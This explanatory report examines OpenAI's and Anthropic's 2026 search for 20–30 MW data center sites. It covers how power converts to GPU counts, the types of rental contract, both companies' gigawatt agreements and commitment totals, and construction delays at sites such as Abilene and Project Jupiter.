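# OpenAI and Anthropic's search for 20 to 30 megawatt data center deals in 2026

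## What a megawatt of data center capacity buys, and how AI companies rent it

On 18 September 2026, CNBC reported, citing people familiar with private talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for data center capacity in blocks of 20 to 30 megawatts. According to 李's account of the CNBC story, *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, Anthropic had made approaches in the UK and the Nordic countries, OpenAI was also looking in the Nordic countries, and both had held talks in the United States. Over the previous year, both companies had signed agreements for hundreds of megawatts at a time, and sometimes for gigawatts.

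A data center is a building that houses computers, supplies them with electricity and removes their heat. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, need very large numbers of specialized chips, and they rent most of the buildings where those chips run. Whether 20 or 30 megawatts is a lot for such a company depends on how many chips that much power can run and on how much working capacity the company already has, which can be far less than it has announced.

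### Why the unit is power

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. The data center industry measures capacity in these units because electricity, more than floor space, usually limits what an AI site can hold. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, lists land, utility power and the physical shell as the constraints on a site. The power limit is set by the grid connection, the utility's approval and equipment that let a site draw a given amount. That limit tends to stay the same for years while operators replace their chips with newer generations, so it is convenient to use in long contracts. Buyers now measure even chip purchases in watts. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes a partnership under which Anthropic will buy up to 2 GW of processors from NVIDIA's competitor AMD.

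Ann Davis Vaughan of The Information, a technology news site, put the available capacity of Wisconsin's main utility at 5.3 GW in December 2025. A 1 GW data center would take nearly a fifth of that, while a 25 MW one would take less than half of one percent.

A site's capacity in megawatts measures its power supply, not how much computing it does. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per megawatt from its current Vera Rubin racks as from its earlier GB200 racks. That is the vendor's best case, on a single model, but even a much smaller gain would mean that two 25 MW sites with racks of different ages do very different amounts of work.

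### From megawatts to chips

Facility power is the total power a site draws, and IT capacity is the part left for the computers after cooling, power conversion and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT capacity, so a site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. NVIDIA assumes a PUE of 1.1 in a planning example for its current racks, while another NVIDIA page gives 1.25 for liquid cooling.

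The conversion to chips then takes two divisions and a multiplication:

GPUs = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per rack × GPUs per rack

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most AI work. The rack in this example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs and is now in full production. NVIDIA rates the rack at 227 kilowatts (kW) at its highest power setting, called MaxP.

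Dividing a 25 MW site's 25,000 kW by 1.1 leaves 22,727 kW for computers. At 227 kW per rack, that is enough for 100 racks, which hold 7,200 GPUs. The same calculation gives 5,760 GPUs for 20 MW and 8,640 for 30 MW, the two ends of the range CNBC reported. For 1 GW, it gives 909,091 kW for computers, 4,004 racks and about 288,000 GPUs.

Those numbers assume that the megawatts are facility power, that the PUE stays at 1.1 even on the hottest day, that every rack has its full rating reserved, and that the GPU racks get all of the IT power, with nothing set aside for storage, separate network equipment or spares. The first assumption is easy to get wrong. If "25 MW" means IT capacity, there is no need to divide by PUE, and the site holds 110 racks, or 7,920 GPUs. 李 does not specify whether the September talks concerned facility power or IT capacity.

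The number of GPUs a megawatt supports varies across other published figures. Hashrate Index lists the same rack at about 190 kW on MaxQ, a lower power setting that gives the most performance per watt. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the server maker Supermicro offers a standard block of 1,152 GPUs for every 5 MW. NVIDIA's planning figure is 400 GPUs per megawatt for sites that run MaxLPS, its power management system.

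| Assumptions | GPUs in 25 MW | GPUs in 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| PUE 1.1, 227 kW per rack | 7,200 | about 288,000 |
| PUE 1.25, 227 kW per rack | 6,336 | about 254,000 |
| PUE 1.1, 190 kW per rack | 8,568 | about 344,000 |
| Supermicro's 5 MW block, repeated | 5,760 | about 230,000 |
| NVIDIA's figure with MaxLPS | 10,000 | 400,000 |

The highest row assumes the use of MaxLPS, which shifts power that one rack has reserved but is not using to another, so an operator can install more racks than the ratings alone would permit. NVIDIA calls its scenario illustrative and is still testing it. The lowest row is Supermicro's 5 MW block, whose 16 racks would draw 3.6 MW at full rating, leaving 1.4 MW for everything else. A reasonable working estimate is 6,000 to 7,000 current GPUs for 25 MW, and 250,000 or somewhat more for 1 GW.

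Installed chips also lose working time to failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving a job's progress so that it can resume). In NVIDIA's example of a 100 MW site, this lost time is equivalent to 10 MW. Facility overhead takes 20 MW (a PUE of 1.25) and losses in the racks take another 10 MW, which leaves 60 MW for AI work. In the same proportions, a 25 MW site would have 15 MW. The lost time does not reduce the number of chips installed, so it does not belong in the formula above, but the tenant still pays for it.

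### Training and inference

AI companies use these chips for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers step by step. The chips all work on the same model and must exchange results constantly, so a large training run usually needs many chips close together on a very fast network. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. Users' requests don't depend on one another, so a company can put copies of a model in separate clusters and send each request to whichever has room. Jabez Tan, an analyst at Structure Research, draws this contrast in 李's account. Training also tends to keep racks closer to their maximum power draw. For its inference tests, NVIDIA provisioned only 136 kW per Vera Rubin rack, which MaxLPS then cut to 101 kW. These are test settings, not ratings, but they suggest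 that a site with fixed power can hold more racks if its tenant uses them for inference.

### Contracted and energized capacity

When a company announces a gigawatt, it usually means contracted capacity, which is everything it has signed for, including sites where nothing has been built. Energized capacity has power and can run computers now. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes makes the same distinction between what Anthropic has under contract and what is powered, permitted and online.

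A data center goes through several stages before it reaches its planned capacity, and builders like to celebrate the early ones. In December 2025, The Information reported that Crusoe, the developer of an OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, had announced the "topping off" of its eighth building there, meaning that the building's structural frame was standing. Crusoe still had to finish the building, and chips had to be installed, before the site could reach its planned 1.2 GW. By then, people in the industry had coined the word "bragawatts" for the largest announcements.

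OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 GW of capacity for 2025, and Anthropic reported 1.4 GW, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. OpenAI projected 30 GW by 2030. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, charts a path for Anthropic to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. A 25 MW site is very small compared with those targets, but it would add a little under 2 percent to Anthropic's reported 2025 capacity, and ten such sites would add almost a fifth.

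Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that, by 30 June 2026, the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Under American accounting rules, a lease starts when the owner makes the asset available to the tenant, so the $321.4 billion is what Anthropic had promised to pay for things it could not yet use.

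### Four ways to rent

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, a tiny sum compared with those leases. It rents almost everything else, and the type of rental determines who loses money when a site is late. A delay leaves the building's owner with construction debt and no income from the site, and leaves the customer without the compute (installed, powered and connected chips) it planned to use. A contract can shift the owner's loss to another party and compensate the customer, but it cannot supply the missing compute.

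Under a **cloud contract**, the customer buys computing as a service from a company such as Amazon, which owns or leases the building, supplies the chips and keeps them running. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for up to 5 GW of capacity and the use of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If an AWS building is finished late, Amazon bears the cost of the building and may be able to serve the customer from one of its many others, but if it can't, the customer has to wait.

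**Neocloud contract.** A neocloud rents out AI chips as its main business. Under the contract, as in the arrangement above, the provider supplies both the chips and the place to run them. But a neocloud has fewer sites to fall back on, and a single contract may depend on one building. Capelouto (2026) reported in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that Anthropic will pay Nscale $45 billion for the first of three buildings, 460 MW in all, at a planned campus in West Virginia that Nscale aims to bring online in 2027.

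The chain can also include more than two companies. BIC Magazine, citing an anonymous source, described a $35 billion agreement in which Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing a Texas site of about 350 MW, where Lambda will run a cloud service for Anthropic. A delay at Hut 8 would delay Lambda's service to Anthropic, and how much the companies would owe one another depends on contracts that are not public.

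In **colocation**, the customer rents space, power and cooling in a data center that other customers also use. The operator owns or leases the building, and the customer brings chips that it owns or leases. When the building is already running, little construction remains, so the customer bears most of the risk of delay. If its chips arrive late, it normally still pays rent on the empty space. When the operator has sold space in an unfinished extension, or is waiting for more power from the utility, the risk is closer to that of a new site.

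In a **powered shell** lease, the landlord provides a building with a power supply but no computers, and the tenant equips it. Usually the landlord bears the cost of delays before the handover and the tenant bears it afterwards, including delays in getting racks delivered, installed and working.

Anthropic's leases of whole sites resemble powered-shell leases, though public descriptions don't specify how much equipment each landlord supplies. The data center company TeraWulf has recorded a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 MW in Kentucky, for delivery across 2027 and 2028. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, traces that lease to Anthropic through TeraWulf's filings. Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture owned by Macquarie-managed funds and the Singaporean investor GIC, which will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic on long terms. Anthropic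 has also discussed leasing directly from a developer with up to 1 GW available, to depend less on cloud providers, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*.

A direct tenant still has to find chips, but it can lease them instead of buying them. Cape Fear Advisors describes an arrangement in which a separate company bought Google's AI chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. The chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. The building, the chips and the computing work can therefore belong to three different parties, under contracts of different lengths. Global Data Center Hub points out that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, while its chip leases run for five. A one-year delay to the building is small compared with a 20-year agreement, but if the chip lease has already started,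 the tenant loses a fifth of its time with the chips.

Customers have some protection if a project runs into trouble. The Information has reported that investors and cloud providers are writing "step-in rights" into their agreements, which let them take over a site if its developer struggles or costs rise. Some customers may walk away, but others have no better option, and one data center chief executive expected that in some cases "the customer will live with it".

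Anthropic may eventually carry more of the risk of delays itself, because a company that owns its data centers has no landlord to absorb the cost of a late building. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

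## The gigawatt agreements of 2025 and 2026

By September 2026, when the talks about small sites became public, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed up for several times the capacity they had in use. OpenAI started with one large public pledge in early 2025 and then looked for partners to fulfil it. Anthropic made most of its commitments in 2026, to cloud companies, chip suppliers and landlords.

### OpenAI's agreements, from Stargate to Ohio

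In January 2025 OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers. OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. The partners planned to build 20 data centers in four years, according to *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, and OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $30 billion a year for computing services.

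AI CERTs, a certification company, puts the Oracle agreement at 4.5 GW and lists two more with chipmakers. AMD is to supply 6 GW of its GPUs, with the first gigawatt shipping in late 2026. NVIDIA signed a letter of intent for 10 GW and promised to invest up to $100 billion in stages. Letters of intent are usually not binding, and according to AI CERTs, NVIDIA had not finalized contracts when Fortune reported on the deal.

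The three agreements add up to 20.5 GW, but that total is misleading because Oracle provides data center capacity while AMD and NVIDIA provide the chips. At Abilene, OpenAI's main Stargate site, NVIDIA systems run in Oracle's cloud, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A new site equipped the same way could count toward both Oracle's and NVIDIA's gigawatts.

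In that post, on 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had already passed 10 GW, having added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. The 10 GW consisted of signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). By then OpenAI was using the name Stargate for all its data center plans, so the count may include sites that involve neither SoftBank nor Oracle. On 17 April, the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that 0.6 GW was operating at Abilene. The six other US sites were still under construction, and Epoch AI projected that all seven together would exceed 9 GW by 2029.

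OpenAI announced another 3.2 GW in July 2026, for a campus in Effingham County, near the Georgia coast. ANI (2026) reported in *OpenAI Plans 3.2 GW AI Data Centre in Georgia* that Georgia Power is to deliver the electricity in phases between 2028 and 2032. Van Brimmer (2026), in *OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia's coast*, puts the price at $20 billion. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes that figure as the least OpenAI expects to spend to qualify for local incentives, and reports that construction needs at least $10 billion more, not counting chips. OpenAI itself is leading the design and financing this time, hoping to build faster and more cheaply.

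The largest agreement came in August, when OpenAI leased a planned 10 GW campus in southern Ohio from SoftBank's company SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The lease runs for 20 years. NVIDIA will back the financing of the first 5 GW, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and become the site's only chip supplier, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. Before the signing, the companies had discussed up to $500 billion of debt, with NVIDIA guaranteeing as much as half. NVIDIA's support therefore seems to cover half the campus, and OpenAI and SB Energy may have to finance the rest without it.

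The Ohio campus would have as much capacity as 400 sites of 25 MW. OpenAI now has about 23 GW signed or planned, assuming its April count did not already include Ohio or Georgia. It has projected 30 GW for 2030, but some of the Georgia electricity will arrive too late to count toward that total.

### Anthropic's agreements with clouds, chipmakers and landlords

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would build data centers in Texas and New York with the developer Fluidstack, with sites opening throughout 2026. Its commitments to cloud companies are larger. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in Anthropic's amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic owes the three companies at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. If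 it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

Anthropic can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Because Anthropic can't drop a cloud contract just because it has found a faster option, most of the rent for any small site would be on top of its cloud payments.

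Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the filings of 26 October and 2 November. An earlier report put the commitment at $200 billion over five years, but Zinner could not establish whether that figure covers the same agreements as the filings.

Anthropic has a separate agreement with Google and Broadcom for Google's AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a page for investors, puts it at about 3.5 GW from 2027 through 2031. The prospectus describes TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The two descriptions probably overlap, but their start dates differ. The AMD agreement covers only chips. Anthropic and AMD want the hardware running in 2027 but had not chosen the data centers when they announced the agreement, and AMD may guarantee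 some of the debt for building them.

Anthropic has agreed to lease buildings from companies much smaller than Amazon or Google. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency miner Riot Platforms agreed to lease it a site for 20 years, according to ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's contract for Nscale's Monarch campus in West Virginia runs for six years.

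| Partner | What Anthropic gets | Price and dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | Data centers in Texas and New York | $50 billion, opening through 2026 | Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Cloud capacity | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Sean |
| Google | Cloud capacity | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Sean |
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW of cloud capacity | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Sean; inter.capital |
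| Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 GW of TPUs | 2027 through 2031 | inter.capital |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW of GPUs | From 2027; AMD invests up to $5 billion in Anthropic | *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* |
| TeraWulf | 401 MW site in Kentucky | 20 years, delivery in 2027 and 2028 | Cape Fear Advisors |
| Riot Platforms | 191 MW site | 20 years | ServerNews |
| Nscale | 460 MW at Monarch | About $45 billion, planned opening in 2027 | Capelouto |
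| Hut 8 and Lambda | Cloud service from a Texas site of about 350 MW | $35 billion | BIC Magazine |

The last four rows add up to about 1.4 GW, as much as the total capacity Anthropic reported for 2025. The other rows, like OpenAI's, may count the same gigawatts twice, since Anthropic could install AMD's chips in a building that it also counts as leased capacity. Anthropic has also contracted for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, but either company can leave the agreement in 2027.

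Theseus Infrastructure is harder to compare with the others because Macquarie's August 2026 announcement gave no size, price or opening date. Macquarie's funds and GIC will put up most of the equity for each project. Anthropic will be the anchor tenant, the main customer whose lease supports the financing. The partners intend to start in the United States, but they still had to find and develop the sites.

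### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's prospectus uses the name Anthropic Direct for a newer way of obtaining compute, in which the company leases chips itself and places them in dedicated facilities. Outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, though Forlini describes the approach as Anthropic setting up its own data centers. Forlini puts the rent under these arrangements at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

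Under this arrangement, Anthropic commits to the building and the chips separately, whereas a cloud contract combines them. It aims "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are chips for AI work). Global Data Center Hub notes that Anthropic uses four families of chips, so a building it leases today can take whichever are available when it opens. The first Anthropic Direct facility began operating in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

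Part of Anthropic's motive is independence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell their own AI products. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own computing needs first. In exchange for more control, Anthropic takes on costs that a cloud provider would otherwise manage. Some planned sites will generate electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no upper limit on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one American colocation provider's power contract.

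Anthropic Direct may also make small sites easier to use. A company that can supply its own leased chips can use colocation space, including a 20 or 30 MW hall in an existing data center, without waiting for a cloud provider to equip it.

### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of what Anthropic has promised to spend range from about $530 billion to $900.9 billion. Much of the confusion comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October. Anthropic left the overall total blank, to be filled in by a later amendment, so readers added up the partial figures themselves.

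Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments grew from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion on 30 June 2026. Over the same six months, its leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. After June, it took on about $245 billion of further minimum obligations. The three amounts sum to $832 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a total of roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns that some of the measures overlap, so any such sum is approximate.

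Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion of commitments with the $125 billion to $150 billion estimate for TPUs, which Anthropic leaves out of its own table of obligations. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but Global Data Center Hub's figures show only about $105 billion of purchase commitments and unstarted leases at that date. The $417 billion more likely covers agreements that Anthropic signed after 2025.

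The $530 billion figure, from Vaughan's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, covers only data center leasing deals and excludes cloud spending minimums.

Anthropic supplied the missing figure on 2 November. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, including those signed after 30 September. Subtracting Vaughan's $530 billion of leases leaves about $365 billion, which is more than the $276.2 billion of cloud minimums, so the figures are compatible. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, because it is the company's own and the most recent. If it leaves out the TPU estimate,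 as the October table did, the full amount is more than $1 trillion.

Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, about 8 percent, falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About half falls due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The first year's payments would average nearly $18 billion a quarter, compared with the $9.9 billion that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Sean notes that the cloud companies earn the minimum payments only as they build, power and hand over each block of capacity.

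### How much was running

OpenAI's signed contracts in April 2026 covered more than five times the 1.9 GW it reported for 2025. Abilene accounts for 0.6 GW of the 1.9 GW. Some of the rest was probably in Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI planned to keep using alongside Stargate, according to IntuitionLabs' *OpenAI Stargate*.

Outside estimates exist for some sites. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of a data center campus at a former coal plant in Barker, New York. Fluidstack leases the buildings, and Anthropic is the likely user of the Google chips inside. In August 2026 the campus had 42 MW of IT capacity running. Epoch AI expected 378 MW in the first quarter of 2027, at a total capital cost of $14.3 billion. A 25 MW site would equal about 7% of that expected capacity, but about 60% of what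 was running in August.

Both companies plan to grow very quickly from their 2025 levels. Anthropic would need to add 3.6 GW in one year, more than two and a half times its 2025 capacity, to follow Parekh's path to 5 GW in 2026.

Cautious planning, as well as late construction, could have left Anthropic short of compute in the meantime. The company buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. At a conference in December 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that buying too little would lose customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible. Its revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. With that much growth, Anthropic could have run short even if every site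 had opened on time, and it acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past.

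## Why gigawatt sites take years and often run late

Much of the gap between the capacity OpenAI and Anthropic have signed for and what they can use comes from long construction schedules rather than missed dates. Deutscher reported that the first 800 MW of OpenAI's 10 GW campus in Ohio should come online in 2028, with construction continuing through 2032. Even if those dates hold, OpenAI will have waited about two years for its first chips there. Delays are harder to plan around because the company often learns of them too late to order a replacement that takes just as long to build.

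People use the word "lag" both for the years a gigawatt site is scheduled to take and for missed completion dates. Either could push an AI company toward smaller sites, but only missed dates would support the claim that construction delays caused the September talks.

Whether a site is late also depends on which target date you use. A developer may give one date in a press release, another in a building permit and a third to investors. The dates can also refer to different events, which can be months apart. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it draws power, and others when its computing clusters are online.

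Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW for the large sites Epoch AI has tracked so far. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's range from construction to operation as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Before any of this work, the developer has to find and buy the land. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, put the time from land purchase to delivery at more than four years in some cases. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts.

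### From empty land to working chips

Developers work on several steps at once, so the opening date depends on the slowest step rather than the combined length of all of them.

Permits can take days or years. Crusoe applied to build a 360 MW gas power plant at Abilene and got approval six days later, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In New Mexico, Oracle's project for OpenAI needed air permits for two gas plants. The applicant asked to limit each plant to just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a major source of pollution. State regulators found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026. Oracle withdrew both applications in April and applied to use fuel cells instead, Knuhtsen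 and colleagues report.

The grid connection is often the longest wait. In Northern Virginia, the country's busiest data center market, the wait has grown from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests for a time, according to Cleanview. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the wait at 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. Part of the problem is requests for projects that will never be built. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large customers, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of data center demand in that queue to be "phantom". Texas now requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, which has slowed speculative filings.

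A site with a power connection still needs transformers, which change the incoming voltage, and switchgear, which controls and protects the circuits. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* gives waits of 128 to 144 weeks for power transformers and 45 to 80 weeks for switchgear. Introl is a vendor, but its figures are consistent with those of Knuhtsen and colleagues, who found that waits exceed a year for most critical equipment and run three to five years for one transformer part, the tap-changer bushing. Large companies order before construction starts and pay in advance to hold a place in the queue, so the waits most affect newcomers with less money.

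Some developers generate their own power to avoid the wait for the grid. In April 2026 at least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites in the US were going to use on-site gas plants, by Epoch AI's count. Crusoe bought 29 turbines based on aircraft engines for Abilene. But in December 2025 The Information reported waits of five to seven years for large gas turbines, and the small ones that developers had turned to instead were nearly sold out until 2028. On-site gas is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, while a typical powered shell costs $9 billion to $11 billion, according to Cleanview. The plants also need an air permit and usually a pipeline, and either can delay the project.

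Construction itself typically takes 12 to 18 months. About 7,000 people worked at Crusoe's Abilene site each day in late 2025, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that construction executives say OpenAI-linked sites are short of specialists such as electricians and pipe fitters.

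These trades matter because installing a data center's power and cooling equipment takes longer than building its shell. The cloud company Nebius and its developer promised the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site in four months. Late deliveries added two months, and then installation took much longer than the shell had. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW took 10 or 11 months in all, which is still very fast for the industry.

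Finance mostly affects how soon a project starts and who owns it. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers and found that it would have to pay far more to borrow than a tenant with better credit, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Lenders offered better terms when Oracle signed the lease. OpenAI and SoftBank negotiated through the autumn of 2025 over who would own a site in Milam County, Texas, and announced a compromise in January 2026. But workers had been clearing the land since September, so the talks don't seem to have stopped the project.

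The chips are installed last. Epoch AI assumes a building is working 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time for interior work, racks and networking. If the cooling and power equipment takes longer to appear, Epoch waits until it is visible before counting the building as working. A new chip design can add to this time. The developer Core Scientific was late delivering a site in Denton, Texas, to the neocloud CoreWeave, and blamed the delay on weather, permits and design changes for NVIDIA's GB200 systems.

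### Abilene, building by building

Crusoe began clearing land for the first buildings at Abilene at the end of May 2024. Under the original schedule, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*, two buildings would have power in the first half of 2025 and six more would be complete in mid-2026. By March 2026, Newsday was reporting that those six would be complete at the end of the year.

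Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the actual dates. Each building has 103 MW of IT capacity.

| Buildings | Promised | Working | Evidence for the working date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power in first half of 2025 | About 26 September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image |
| 2 | Power in first half of 2025 | About 24 December 2025 | State filing, satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026 | Between late May and 10 September 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate, Oracle's statement |
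| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Oracle's statement |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026, later the end of 2026 | About 1 November 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate only |

Building 1 received its first racks in June 2025, so it may have had power by the promised date, although it wasn't fully operational until September. Crusoe announced on 30 September that the whole first phase was live. Cleanview treats both buildings as operational from that date, 12 months after vertical construction began, and calls it the fastest build it has measured. Epoch AI is more cautious about Building 2, which still had trucks and construction equipment around it that week.

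The clearest delays at Abilene were to Buildings 3 and 4, whose permits gave March 2026 for completion. On 22 April Oracle said that 200 MW was operational at the site, which is the capacity of only the first two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the next two were working by 23 May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote in June that they were still not online. They were at least two months late. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI's November date for Buildings 7 and 8 is based on how long Building 3 took from a similar stage.

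Based on this timeline, Epoch AI's April estimate of 0.6 GW for Abilene was also too high, because it counted four working buildings when there were probably only two. Abilene therefore accounted for closer to 0.3 GW of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for 2025.

Power supply may have contributed to the delay. The site's older 200 MW substation could supply the first two buildings, but the 1 GW substation was still unfinished in January 2026. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the site offline for days at a time during the first winter, according to The Information, as cited by Cleanview.

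If the last two buildings did open around 1 November, Abilene took 29 months to go from land clearing to more than 1 GW of facility power, within Epoch AI's median of 2 to 2.5 years. Crusoe missed its dates while building at about the normal speed for a site this large, which suggests that its schedule was too optimistic.

The Abilene site can't grow much further on grid power for now. Oracle's Larry Ellison said in January 2025 that it could have as many as 20 buildings. The Information reported that the Texas grid operator can supply only eight until new transmission lines are built, and that people involved in the projects expected the lines to take several years.

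OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW but decided against it in early 2026. The Information reported that Oracle considered going ahead for another customer but also dropped out, and rejected the idea that demand for AI computing was cooling. OpenAI chose to put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* gives opening dates of September and November 2027 for Microsoft's two buildings. The expansion could not have relieved a shortage in 2026, so OpenAI's decision is weak evidence of how badly it needed compute that year.

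### Sites in New Mexico, Texas and Indiana

Oracle's New Mexico project for OpenAI, Project Jupiter, has slipped much further than Abilene. In September 2025, Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave 2026 as the expected delivery date. In June 2026, Oracle told investors to expect deliveries to begin in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects completion at the end of 2028, and SemiAnalysis does not expect the site to have power until 2029.

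The main problem is the gas supply. Satellite images showed structural work on the main data center buildings by June 2026, but the fuel cells that are to power them, up to 2.45 GW, need natural gas from a pipeline that doesn't exist yet. New Mexico's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused the route across state land in March and again in July, citing water use and emissions, according to Stan (2026), in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*. The pipeline company has moved its opening from 15 August 2026 to 1 February 2027. An Energy Aspects analyst quoted by 杨, in *甲骨文一度跌5%，“星际之门”关键AI数据中心配套天然气管道延期*, expects it to open in the second half of 2027 at the earliest and thinks it might be cancelled.

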